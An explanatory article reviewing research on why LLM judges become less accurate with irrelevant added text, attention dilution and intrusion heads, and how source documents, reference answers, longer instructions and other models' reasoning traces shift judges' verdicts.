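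It is hard to predict which questions added text will affect. Across models, the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00, so added text that hurts one model on a question usually doesn't hurt another. The changes were somewhat larger on questions where a model was already unsure (a correlation of about 0.2), but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. Training a raw model to be a helpful assistant can increase the harm. This training raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on MMLU from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the fall in the worst-hit tenth also grew, from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

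A little reasoning helped a lot. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, the fall in its worst-hit tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 also became much steadier when Zhang and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from none to low, but going from medium to high did not improve the worst cases further. At high effort, it made few of the calculation errors that the pseudo-words had caused before, though it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or solved the wrong problem.

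The instability figures may understate how much a particular string of pseudo-words matters. Δᵢ averages over ten strings before the calculation takes the absolute value, so a question that five strings helped and five hurt could count as unaffected. Δᵢ also measures a change in how often the model is right, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean the answer flips in every run. A model that went from always being right to being right half the time would give a wrong answer in only half the runs.

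### How attention spreads out

The simplest explanation for these losses concerns attention, the operation by which a language model gathers information from its input. A model has many layers, each containing several attention heads. When the model is about to write its next word, each head gives every earlier token a score. A token's weight is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The head then collects information from each token in proportion to its weight.

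Because the weights add up to 1, whatever a distractor receives comes out of the share for other tokens. Researchers call this attention dilution. (Apart from the name, it has no connection with the dilution effect in psychology.) Suppose one relevant token scores 7 points higher than each of n distractors, which all score the same. Its weight is

e⁷ / (e⁷ + n)

Since e⁷ is about 1,097, a hundred distractors barely matter, but ten thousand take most of the weight.

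| Number of distractors | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 |

Real models can do much better than this. The required advantage grows slowly, because each tenfold increase in distractors raises it by only about 2.3 points of score. An advantage of 11.6 would restore the weight of 0.92 among ten thousand distractors, and training can teach some heads to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens by that much. Not every head has to do this, because later layers can build on what a few heads find. Earlier work, which Gao and colleagues followed, traces most of this retrieval to about 1–2% of a model's heads. A relevant passage also has many tokens, whose weights add up. Even a low weight can sometimes be enough, since the information from thousands of unrelated tokens may point in no consistent direction and largely cancel out.

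Hard distractors are a problem because their scores are close to those of the relevant passage. In the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues found that the relevant passage scored 7 to 10 points above easy distractors (sentences about grass and sky), but only 2 to 3 points above hard ones. Hard distractors scored 5.83 points higher than easy ones on average, so one hard token draws about 340 times as much weight as an easy one. When a tenth of the filler is hard, that tenth takes about 97% of the weight that goes to distractors.

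These measurements can reproduce the shape of the accuracy curve. Suppose a relevant passage of 125 tokens sits among 128,000 tokens of filler, and scores 8.3 points above every easy filler token and 2.5 above every hard one. If all the filler is easy, the passage's weight is 125 / (125 + 128,000·e⁻⁸·³), or about 0.80. The weight falls to about 0.10 when 10% of the filler is hard, and to about 0.01 when all of it is. Nearly 90% of the drop has therefore happened by the time 10% of the filler is hard. Accuracy falls less abruptly than the weight, which would make sense if a model can still answer some questions when its retrieval heads give the passage little weight.

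Other results show that dilution isn't the whole explanation. Masked filler receives no attention weight, so it can't dilute anything, but it still lowered the small models' accuracy by up to 50 points. Ten tokens of pseudo-words are too few to dilute much, but they still changed some of GPT-5.5's answers. Gao and colleagues also tried to counter dilution by dividing all of Llama's attention scores by 0.9, which gives high-scoring tokens a larger share of the weight. Accuracy fell, with or without hard distractors. The researchers suggest that the change disrupted calculations that the model had learned with unaltered scores.

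### From an irrelevant word to a weaker answer

Attention weights show how much a head reads from each token, but not what it does with the information. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces what heads do with it in five open models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The paper's running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", which the model should complete with "Berlin".

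A model gives every possible next word an output score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Putting "Germany's capital city is Berlin" in front of the sentence raised the output score of "Berlin" by 4.8, while putting "Computers are useful" there lowered it by 1.1. If the other scores stayed the same, a drop of 1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third of what they were. The remark about computers doesn't mention another capital, so it isn't obvious why it should lower the score of "Berlin".

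The early part of the process works much as it should. As the text passes through the layers, the model adds related information to its representations of the words. It adds facts about Germany to "Germany" and words related to computers to "Computers". The irrelevant sentence leaves the information added to "Germany" practically unchanged, so the model hasn't lost those facts.

Certain heads, which Kukreja and colleagues call parroting heads, then copy content from earlier words to the last position, from which the model predicts the next word. To test this, they replaced the information at one source word with that of another word and kept the attention weights fixed. The heads' output at the last position shifted towards the new word. Some of this copying continued after they removed the repeated pattern that normally triggers it. "Computers" can therefore reach the last position although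 nothing in the question calls for it.

Other heads, in the middle layers, attend selectively to text that could answer the question. In these tests, they gave about 1% of their attention to an unrelated phrase, compared with 19% to 27% to the correct answer when it appeared in a suitable sentence. Irrelevant text can still affect the model's answer, because other heads have already moved irrelevant content to the last position or are still affected by it.

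Kukreja and colleagues gave each attention head an intrusion score to find the heads most closely connected with the loss. For each example, they multiplied the head's attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct support for the right answer, counting a rise as zero. The head's score is the average of these products across examples. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads, and most of them are in the last third of the layers.

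When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads promoted words from it and related words. This content had almost no direct effect on the output score for "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because the heads passed on less information from the question. The pattern is clearest in GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest of the five models, where the heads' combined support for the right answer fell by 2.95 and only 0.04 of that came from content they took from the irrelevant sentence.

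Dilution may explain some of this, since attention that goes to "Computers" is no longer available for "Germany". In GPT-2 XL, the irrelevant sentence drew about a quarter of these heads' attention, partly from words in the question. In Llama-3.1-8B it drew 9%, nearly all of it from a marker at the start of the text that carries little information. The weakening in Llama was mainly in the information that the heads took from the last position, so something must already have changed there.

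The evidence so far is only correlational, so Kukreja and colleagues tested whether the intrusion heads cause the loss. They left a short irrelevant statement in the input but replaced the output of the twenty top-scoring heads with the output those heads gave without the statement. This restored 93% of the lost support for the right answer in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Pythia-6.9B, but only 24% in Llama-3.1-8B and 18% in Mistral-7B. Replacing the output of twenty random heads restored 5% or less. The intrusion heads clearly contribute to the loss, but in the two stronger models most of it must arise elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit the account well, because the short irrelevant statements raised its support for the right answer.

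In the pseudo-word experiments, random letter strings changed answers despite having almost no words in common with the question or its answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a tendency to copy words from the input can't by itself explain this. A mechanism that weakens the right answer also doesn't explain why so many answers improved.

### Hiding the added text from ten heads

If a few heads cause part of the damage, stopping them from attending to the irrelevant text should undo some of it. Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, and left out heads that also help the model use relevant passages. They selected the heads only once, using simple factual sentences like the one about Berlin. Then they masked the added text from those heads alone and tested the models on four other tasks, including GSM-IC.

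On those arithmetic problems, one irrelevant sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64% to 47%, and masking brought it back to 59%. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 66% to 38% and recovered to 51%. Across the four tasks, masking restored 56.9% of the lost accuracy on average, but the results were uneven. On questions that require facts from two Wikipedia passages, eight added paragraphs cut Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and masking raised it to 47%. With four added paragraphs, masking did not improve accuracy. Kukreja and colleagues report two recovery figures for a set of medical questions, 63.3% and 45.3%. The second comes from a comparison limited to conditions with complete results.

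They also report a 97.6% recovery from a more drastic intervention, which replaces the model's entire internal state at the last position with its state from a run without distractors. In three of the four models, the replacement took place at layer 30 of 32, by which point the model had almost finished computing its answer in the run without distractors. One would expect a high recovery from handing over a nearly finished answer. The method also requires a copy of the input without distractors, which could simply be given to the model instead.

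It is unclear how far these findings apply to the models that people now use as judges. Most of the analysis of individual heads covers the base versions, not trained as assistants, of five open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A smaller comparison of the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B found that their heads ranked similarly, but masking ten intrusion heads barely changed the right answer's output score in either version. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were included in only one test, which used the drastic intervention. In that test, irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems still lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 57.8% to 40.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 90% to 84%. Masking also requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies that sell judges through a web service don't usually provide.

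The more serious limit for a judge is that a developer has to specify which text to hide, because the mask does not distinguish useful passages from useless ones. When Kukreja and colleagues put an irrelevant passage and a useful one in the same input and hid both from the selected heads, the right answer became less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

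## Which added documents help a judge, and which make it less accurate?

A judge usually becomes much more accurate when it can read the source material that the output had to follow. Other additions help less reliably, and some that look helpful make the judge less accurate. The most direct evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who gave judges the same outputs repeatedly and changed only the accompanying text.

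### Reading the same output twice

Each comparison uses outputs with known errors, most of which human annotators marked. A judge reads every output twice, once without the source and once with it. The model, its settings and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so any difference between the two readings must come from the source or from chance, since a judge's response varies a little from run to run. To reduce this variation, Kumar and colleagues collected three responses for each reading. When the judge gave a verdict, they took the majority. When it listed faults, they counted every fault that appeared in any response, which raises recall but also the number of false complaints.

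On 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 marked errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model, found 366 errors without the retrieved passages and 514 with them. With the passages, it found 173 errors that it had missed without them, but it also missed 25 that it had found, which the totals alone don't show.

The size of this gain depends on what counts as finding an error. Kumar and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether each complaint referred to a marked error. Under a simpler rule, which gives credit whenever the judge quotes the erroneous text, the judge found 95% of the errors without the passages and 92% with them. That rule gives too much credit to a judge that quotes nearly everything. Without the passages, the judges in a related test flagged 73–80% of the text of answers that contained no errors, so they could hardly avoid quoting the real errors in other answers. The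 more convincing results come from collections that label each sentence or claim separately, so complaints don't have to be matched to errors.

The results also warrant caution because Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and their paper is a preprint. They wrote down predictions before most of the runs, but kept them in a private repository, so outsiders can't check the dates. Of the 81 predicted results they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the thresholds they had set. Most of the failures were quantitative predictions from the study's underlying theory, which compares judges with thermostats and other regulators. The broad comparisons between inputs mostly held, so the measurements deserve more confidence than the theory.

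### What the true source adds

LLM-AggreFact is a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues drew 1,100 claims from its eleven parts and gave them to three judges. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its balanced accuracy without the documents was only 0.012 higher.

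The documents reduced both kinds of mistake for Gemini. It wrongly flagged 43% of the supported claims without them and 15% with them. Its balanced accuracy implies that it caught about 58% of the unsupported claims without the documents and 74% with them. At these error rates, if one system's true rate of unsupported claims were 10 points higher than another's, Gemini would report a gap of about 1.5 points without the documents and 6 points with them.

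A more expensive judge made better use of the source. Kumar and colleagues scored the judges on RAGTruth by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. With the passages, Opus scored 0.476 and Gemini scored 0.336. Without them, Opus scored 0.217. Three judges are too few to show that no judge could manage without the source. One with wider knowledge might recognize more false claims from memory, though not errors like the one about the second floor.

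Checking the output alone more closely didn't solve the problem either. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini a tool that looked for contradictions within the answer, its recall fell from 65% to 30%, and its false complaints fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. Most of the marked errors contradicted the source without making the answer inconsistent with itself.

Judging responses is hard even with the source documents. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of responses based on supplied documents, in which the judge must pick the better response in each pair. According to *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the pairs test refusal, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Some criteria are conditional. For example, a judge should compare completeness only if the two responses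 are equally factual. The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% "consistent accuracy", which requires picking the right response in both orders of presentation, so guessing each time would score 25%.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark also can't measure the documents' effect, because the judge always has them. But it shows that a judge with all the relevant material can still choose badly, either by misreading the documents or by applying the criteria in the wrong order.

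### Errors that the source doesn't reveal

The source helped much less in some of Kumar and colleagues' other tests. On long documents with summaries, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, and on dialogues from 0.614 to 0.639. Both changes could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't use such long documents, and asking it to restate the document first made it less accurate.

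A judge missed more translation errors when it was also shown the source text. Professional translators had marked errors in translations from English into German and Russian. When the judge saw the English sentence along with the translation, its recall of these errors fell by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian. Kumar and colleagues propose, but didn't test, that the English sentence drew the judge's attention to whether the translation kept the meaning, and away from faults in the German or Russian text itself.

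This is consistent with a broader comparison of 49 types of error, which the researchers sorted by where the evidence for the error lies before looking at the results. A reader can spot a grammatical mistake from the output alone, but has to check the article to spot an invented quotation. On average, giving the judge the source lowered recall by 10 points for errors fully visible in the output and raised it by 21 points for errors whose evidence lies entirely outside it. The rank correlation between evidence location and change in recall was 0.65 across all 49 types, and 0.58 without the two sets of translations. Many of the types come from the same collections, however, so they aren't 49 independent pieces of evidence.

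### One good summary among many

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test item, and it is much shorter than the source, so showing it to the judge may seem an obvious choice. Kumar and colleagues tried this with FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people labelled each sentence as correct or faulty. Each article also comes with a summary written by a person, which served as the reference answer. Gemini judged 632 sentences in four conditions.

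| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article improved its verdicts because the judge wrongly flagged fewer correct sentences. Adding the reference summary as well undid about three quarters of that improvement. With both documents, the judge caught about 28 more faulty sentences than with the article alone, but it wrongly flagged about 120 more correct ones. Adding only the reference summary did not improve the verdicts.

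The reference summary was correct, but it could still make the judge less accurate because good summaries of the same news article don't all select the same facts. Suppose an article contains ten facts worth reporting and two summaries each pick four of them at random. On average, they will share 4 × 4/10 = 1.6 facts. The other 2.4 facts in the summary under review, or 60% of its content, will be true but missing from the reference. If the judge treats missing facts as unsupported, it will flag all of them. Real summaries overlap more because good writers agree about the main news, but they often differ in the details.

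This explains why a reference is a poor substitute for the article. It doesn't explain why the judge would use it when the article is also available and could confirm every one of those facts. The two-cue formula from the earlier example, s − w(s − q), gives a rough measure of how far it did so. Take the judge's reading against the article as the first cue (s = 0.769) and its reading against the reference as the second (q = 0.552). A balanced accuracy of 0.618 with both texts means that

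w = (0.769 − 0.618) / (0.769 − 0.552) ≈ 0.70

The judge behaved as if it followed the reference in about 70% of the cases where the two readings differed. The article still had some influence, since the judge flagged fewer correct sentences with both texts than with the reference alone. But the judge should have followed the better evidence far more often.

Kumar and colleagues think the judge relied on the reference because it allowed a shorter comparison, but they call this an interpretation. The judge may also have treated the reference as a model of what a summary should contain, and so marked any departure from it as a fault. If so, clearer instructions about the reference's purpose might help.

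The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because two further runs gave 0.619 and 0.627. But all three runs used the same summaries and judge, and nobody knows whether a stronger judge would make the same mistake. There is also some evidence that references can help with open-ended work. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, compared judges with a method that checks only whether two responses draw on the same source. They report that the judges could compete with this method only when they had reference answers and results were combined over many pairs. The judges had to separate faithful responses from distorted ones, which is a coarser task than finding the faulty sentences in one summary.

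### Questions with one right answer

The problem with the reference should disappear when only one answer is acceptable. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from HaluEval, a dataset that gives each question a correct answer, an invented answer and a short passage of supporting knowledge.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.790 |
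| Question | 54% | 0.645 |
| Question and supporting passage | 15% | 0.852 |
| Question and reference answer | 4% | 0.919 |

In this test, the reference helped the judge more than the passage did. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by 0.051, and two further runs gave almost the same result. Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the judge only has to notice the match. On a fairer measure, the share of invented answers the judge caught, the reference's lead over the passage was much smaller (88% against 85%). Kumar and colleagues ran this test after their planned experiments, so their predictions don't cover it.

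This agrees with an earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, that reference answers reduce a judge's failures on mathematics and reasoning, where most problems have one correct result. Code and proofs are less clear cases because they may have only one correct outcome but many acceptable ways to reach it. A judge that compares the steps with a reference could therefore make the same mistake as with the summaries.

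In the first two rows of the table, taking away the question raised the balanced accuracy of a judge without the supporting passage from 0.645 to 0.790, although Kumar and colleagues had predicted a drop. With the question, the judge's recall was only slightly higher, at about 83% instead of 78%, but it flagged 54% of correct answers instead of 20%.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question prompted the judge to think of its own answer and use it as an unverified reference. If that answer was wrong, the judge would reject the correct one. However, the prompts with and without the question also differed in wording, which may account for some of the change.

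The judge's success with the answer alone is also odd, since nobody can tell whether a name or a date is right without knowing the question. The judge probably relied on differences in style or length between the invented answers in HaluEval and the correct ones. The question may then have distracted it from these differences, which exist only in this collection. On RAGTruth, showing the question to judges that did not have the passages changed their F1 scores by less than 0.02 in either direction. These results don't justify hiding the question, but when a judge has no source to check against, the question may encourage it to check the answer against its own memory.

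### When the judge's own knowledge wins

In the summaries example, a judge relied too much on a reference, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found judges relying on one too little. They told thirteen judges to grade answers by how well the answers agreed with the reference provided, then replaced the reference with a different one.

In one of their examples, the original reference is the Italian goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible replacement is another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. A random replacement is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. For each question, Lee and colleagues had one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement. When the replacement is the reference, the judge should accept the second answer and reject the first, even if that seems strange. Human annotators checked all the cases.

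The table shows how many points of accuracy five of the judges lost after random replacements. The questions come from NQ-Open (general questions), SciQ (science), PopQA (facts about people and things) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time).

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
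| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The losses came mainly from rejecting answers that matched the new reference. On the science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.8%, the score a judge would get by rejecting every answer. Llama's fell to 36.2%, so it must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference, presumably because they were true and matched what it had learned in training.

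Several further tests suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the loss. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own wrong answer as the replacement, the loss nearly disappeared. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Plausible replacements generally caused much smaller losses than random ones. With more forceful instructions to follow the reference, GPT-4o still lost 22.5 points on the general questions, down from 37.3.

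Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't solve the problem, citing cases where a larger model did worse than a smaller one in the same family. But GPT-5 lost less than 3 points everywhere, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost far less than the ordinary one. The problem had largely disappeared in the newest models tested, at least for short factual answers.

It is also debatable whether a judge should accept a reference that it knows to be false. Lee and colleagues define the correct verdict as the one that follows the reference, and a developer who wants repeatable grading would agree. But some reference answers are wrong, and a judge that rejects an absurd one may be usefully flagging a mistake. It would be more worrying if a judge rejected a reference that was right because the world had changed since the judge's training. Reassuringly, the judges followed the reference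 more closely on questions about fast-changing facts.

Judges of safety show a similar pattern. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to decide whether users' requests were safe. One set of 194 requests contained slang or references to events from after July 2024, which most of the judges were unlikely to know. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 and brought some weaker models close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already understood them. The judges were also more likely to change their verdicts on requests with rare words.

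Together, these studies suggest that a judge gives an added text more weight when its training covered little of the subject. A reference summary can easily sway its verdict on a news article that wasn't in its training data, but an added text is much less likely to sway it on the chemistry in a school textbook. In both cases, the weight doesn't depend on whether the added text is the best evidence for the verdict. That would explain how judges can rely too heavily on a reference in one task and ignore it in another.

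### The wrong source and the buried source

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong source with placebo context, replacing the passages for each RAGTruth answer with those for another item matched for task and length.

| Shown with the answer | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another item's passages | 76% | 20.9 |
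| The right passages | 92% | 7.5 |

The judge found more errors when given the wrong passages, even though they contained no information about those errors. It was flagging more text, and some of the additional complaints happened to identify real errors. We would expect the same from a worthless cue that always suggests a fault. False complaints can do further harm when a system revises its work in response, as Kumar and colleagues also found.

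The exact increase in false complaints is uncertain. The figure of 12.4 comes from 100 error-free answers, while the figure for the wrong passages comes from 50. Pooling three responses also inflates both figures.

This result doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was distracted, because the prompt presented the passages as the source. Passages about something else don't support an answer about house prices, so a judge that treated them as the source would be right to flag nearly every claim. A careful person would notice that the passages belonged to another question and say so. The judge's failure to do this is a weakness, but a different one from losing track of the relevant text in a long input.

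Alloula and colleagues also shuffled their explanations, so that each request came with an explanation of a term from some other request, and saw no notable drop in performance. The role of the added text may explain why the two studies differ. A judge of factual support has a reason to flag an answer that the supposed source doesn't mention, while a safety judge has no reason to flag a request because it fails to mention a piece of slang.

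Irrelevant explanations can change individual verdicts even when the average stays stable. The judges that changed their verdicts most often in response to useful explanations also tended to do so in response to irrelevant ones. One of them, Nemotron-safety-guard, changed its verdicts most often in all four comparisons. A judge chosen because it responds readily to new information may therefore also change its verdicts in response to irrelevant text.

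Adding irrelevant documents to the right source did much less harm than replacing it. With the source alone, the judge found 92.3% of the marked errors in the RAGTruth answers. This fell to 90.3% with two irrelevant documents, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. Even with ten, the judge kept about 85% of the improvement in recall from having the source. The irrelevant documents were easy to tell apart from the source. The experiments on long inputs suggest that passages on the same topic would do more harm, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test them.

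They found the same contrast when models answered questions instead of judging answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45% of 500 HaluEval questions correctly with no supporting material, 95% with the right passage and 20% with a passage from another question. Adding three irrelevant documents to the right passage made little difference. A model can often pick out the right passage from irrelevant text, but may not notice when it is missing.

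### Longer instructions

A judge also reads its instructions, which developers often lengthen in the hope of better verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared three versions of a prompt for grading exam answers. The shortest only stated the task. The second added more detailed instructions and four examples. The longest contained detailed rules, a procedure for reasoning step by step and more examples.

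The level of detail changed accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance. But it changed the kind of mistake the judges made. Wrong answers they accepted made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. A judge with the average accuracy of 96.5% would make 21 errors on the 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, it would wrongly accept about 17 answers and wrongly reject about 4. With the longest, it would wrongly accept about 11 and wrongly reject about 10.

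The prompt mattered more on difficult cases. Changing its level of detail flipped 2.5% of verdicts overall, but 17.5% on the 47 answers where the judges disagreed most. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges rate sentences for toxicity, a more subjective task than marking exam answers. The longest prompt reduced the average gap between their ratings and human ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Much of this improvement came from clearing up confusion about one scale, which ran from −3 to 3. The longer prompts made almost no difference to ratings of positive and negative sentiment.

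More detail about possible faults can make a judge too strict. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge whether responses met constraints such as a word limit or a required format. Giving it a list of 25 types of constraint raised recall by 7.7 points but the false-positive rate by 19 points, so balanced accuracy fell by more than 5 points. In a separate test on 166 RAGTruth answers, they told the judge what requirements each answer had to meet. This removed an average of 3.6 false complaints per error-free answer but didn't help the judge find more errors. A general list of possible faults may lead the judge to look for more problems, while a statement of what counts as a fault in this task may help it ignore things that aren't faults, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to establish this.

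Instructions also have limited effect on a judge that already has firm standards. The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested were about equally accurate with and without a written definition of safety, probably because the definition resembled the one they had learned in training. The researchers then altered the definition. In one version, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. In another, even a neutral request for information about a dangerous subject counted as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed only about 5%.

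The judges could follow an unusual rule. When the definition made only ball sports unsafe, most of them classified every sports request correctly. Alloula and colleagues then repeated the altered safety definitions without any mention of safety, and asked the judges to sort the requests into "1" and "2". The judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often as before, though still less often than the definitions required.

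## Does seeing another model's reasoning make a judge more accurate?

In most experiments so far, seeing a reasoning trace has changed how readily a judge accepts answers more than it has improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Unlike a source passage or a reference answer, a trace comes from the model under review, and it nearly always supports the answer that the model gave. It can reveal a mistake that the answer alone would not show, but it also gives the judge an argument for accepting a wrong answer.

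### The same answers with and without a trace

Tu and colleagues made the fullest comparison, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and those in HotpotQA require combining several facts. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH500 contains competition mathematics. Three sizes of Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning traces. Up to ten judges read each answer twice, once alone and once with its trace. They had no reference answer and had to give a verdict without reasoning first.

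The table shows results for six of the judges on Natural Questions, where Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and 23.2% of them were right. The first column comes from the study, and the other three follow from its published error rates.

| Judge | Agreement with the truth, without → with trace | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
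| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.0% → 41.4% | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% | 0.68 → 0.60 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces mislead weak judges, while strong judges can partly use them as evidence. The weak judges became much too lenient. Qwen3-8B had rejected about half of the wrong answers, but it accepted most of those once it saw the reasoning.

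The improvement in the strong judges is less certain. With the traces, Claude accepted 81 fewer wrong answers but rejected 40 more right ones. Its accuracy rose because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by more than three to one. If 90% of the answers had been right and Claude's error rates on right and wrong answers had stayed the same, the traces would have cut its accuracy from about 89% to 60%. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, of the ten judges, had a higher balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) with the traces.

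Claude's rejections may also have meant only that it was unsure, not that it judged the answer wrong. Tu and colleagues told the judge to reply "certain" if it was sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and they counted "uncertain" as a rejection. A trace can contain good reasons for doubt. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States. It considered 1957, the reference answer, but settled on 1958. The trace shows the judge a rival date that the answer alone doesn't mention. Similar hesitation before a correct answer could lead a careful judge to reply "uncertain".

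The size of the effect also varied within the study. In a separate test on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, 36.6% of which were right. It agreed with the truth 63.4% of the time without the traces and 63.3% with them, compared with a drop of 25 points in the main experiment. The reason for the difference isn't clear. Qwen3-8B agreed with the truth about equally often (63.2%) when it gave its verdict immediately after answering, so knowing that an answer was its own made little difference.

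### Higher accuracy, fewer errors caught

On GSM8K, seeing the traces raised Qwen3-8B's plain accuracy as a judge but lowered its balanced accuracy, because it began to accept almost every answer and nearly all the answers were right. Plain accuracy on this set rose for all ten judges when they saw the traces, while balanced accuracy fell for seven of them, in some cases by very little.

The traces also changed far more verdicts than the averages suggest. Claude's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 66% to 70%, but on 14% of the whole set it accepted a right answer without the trace and rejected it with the trace. Its total of wrongly rejected answers fell slightly, so it must have switched from rejecting a right answer to accepting it on about 18% of the set. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the judges' responses varied from run to run.

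Tu and colleagues also built a balanced set from MATH500, with 70 right answers and 70 wrong ones. Plain and balanced accuracy are the same on this set, and a judge that accepts everything scores only 50%. Five of the six judges were less accurate when they saw the traces. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 80% to 56.4%, because it accepted 61 of the 70 wrong answers instead of 24. GPT-4o's fell from 95.7% to 90%. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 each lost about two points, or only two to three answers. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 52.9% to 63.6%, mainly because it rejected fewer right answers.

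### Traces from a stronger model

Strong judges coped with Qwen3-8B's traces partly because Qwen3-8B is a small model. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces for Natural Questions, every judge accepted many more wrong answers after reading its reasoning.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers accepted, without → with trace | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers accepted, without → with trace |
|---|---|---|
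| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% → 81% | 30% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 34% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

When no trace was present, every judge accepted a smaller share of DeepSeek's wrong answers than of Qwen3-8B's, so DeepSeek's wrong answers weren't more convincing on their own. Adding the traces lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the truth from 88% to 51.6% and Claude's from 90% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces looked plausible and well organized even when the answer was wrong, but they didn't measure these qualities.

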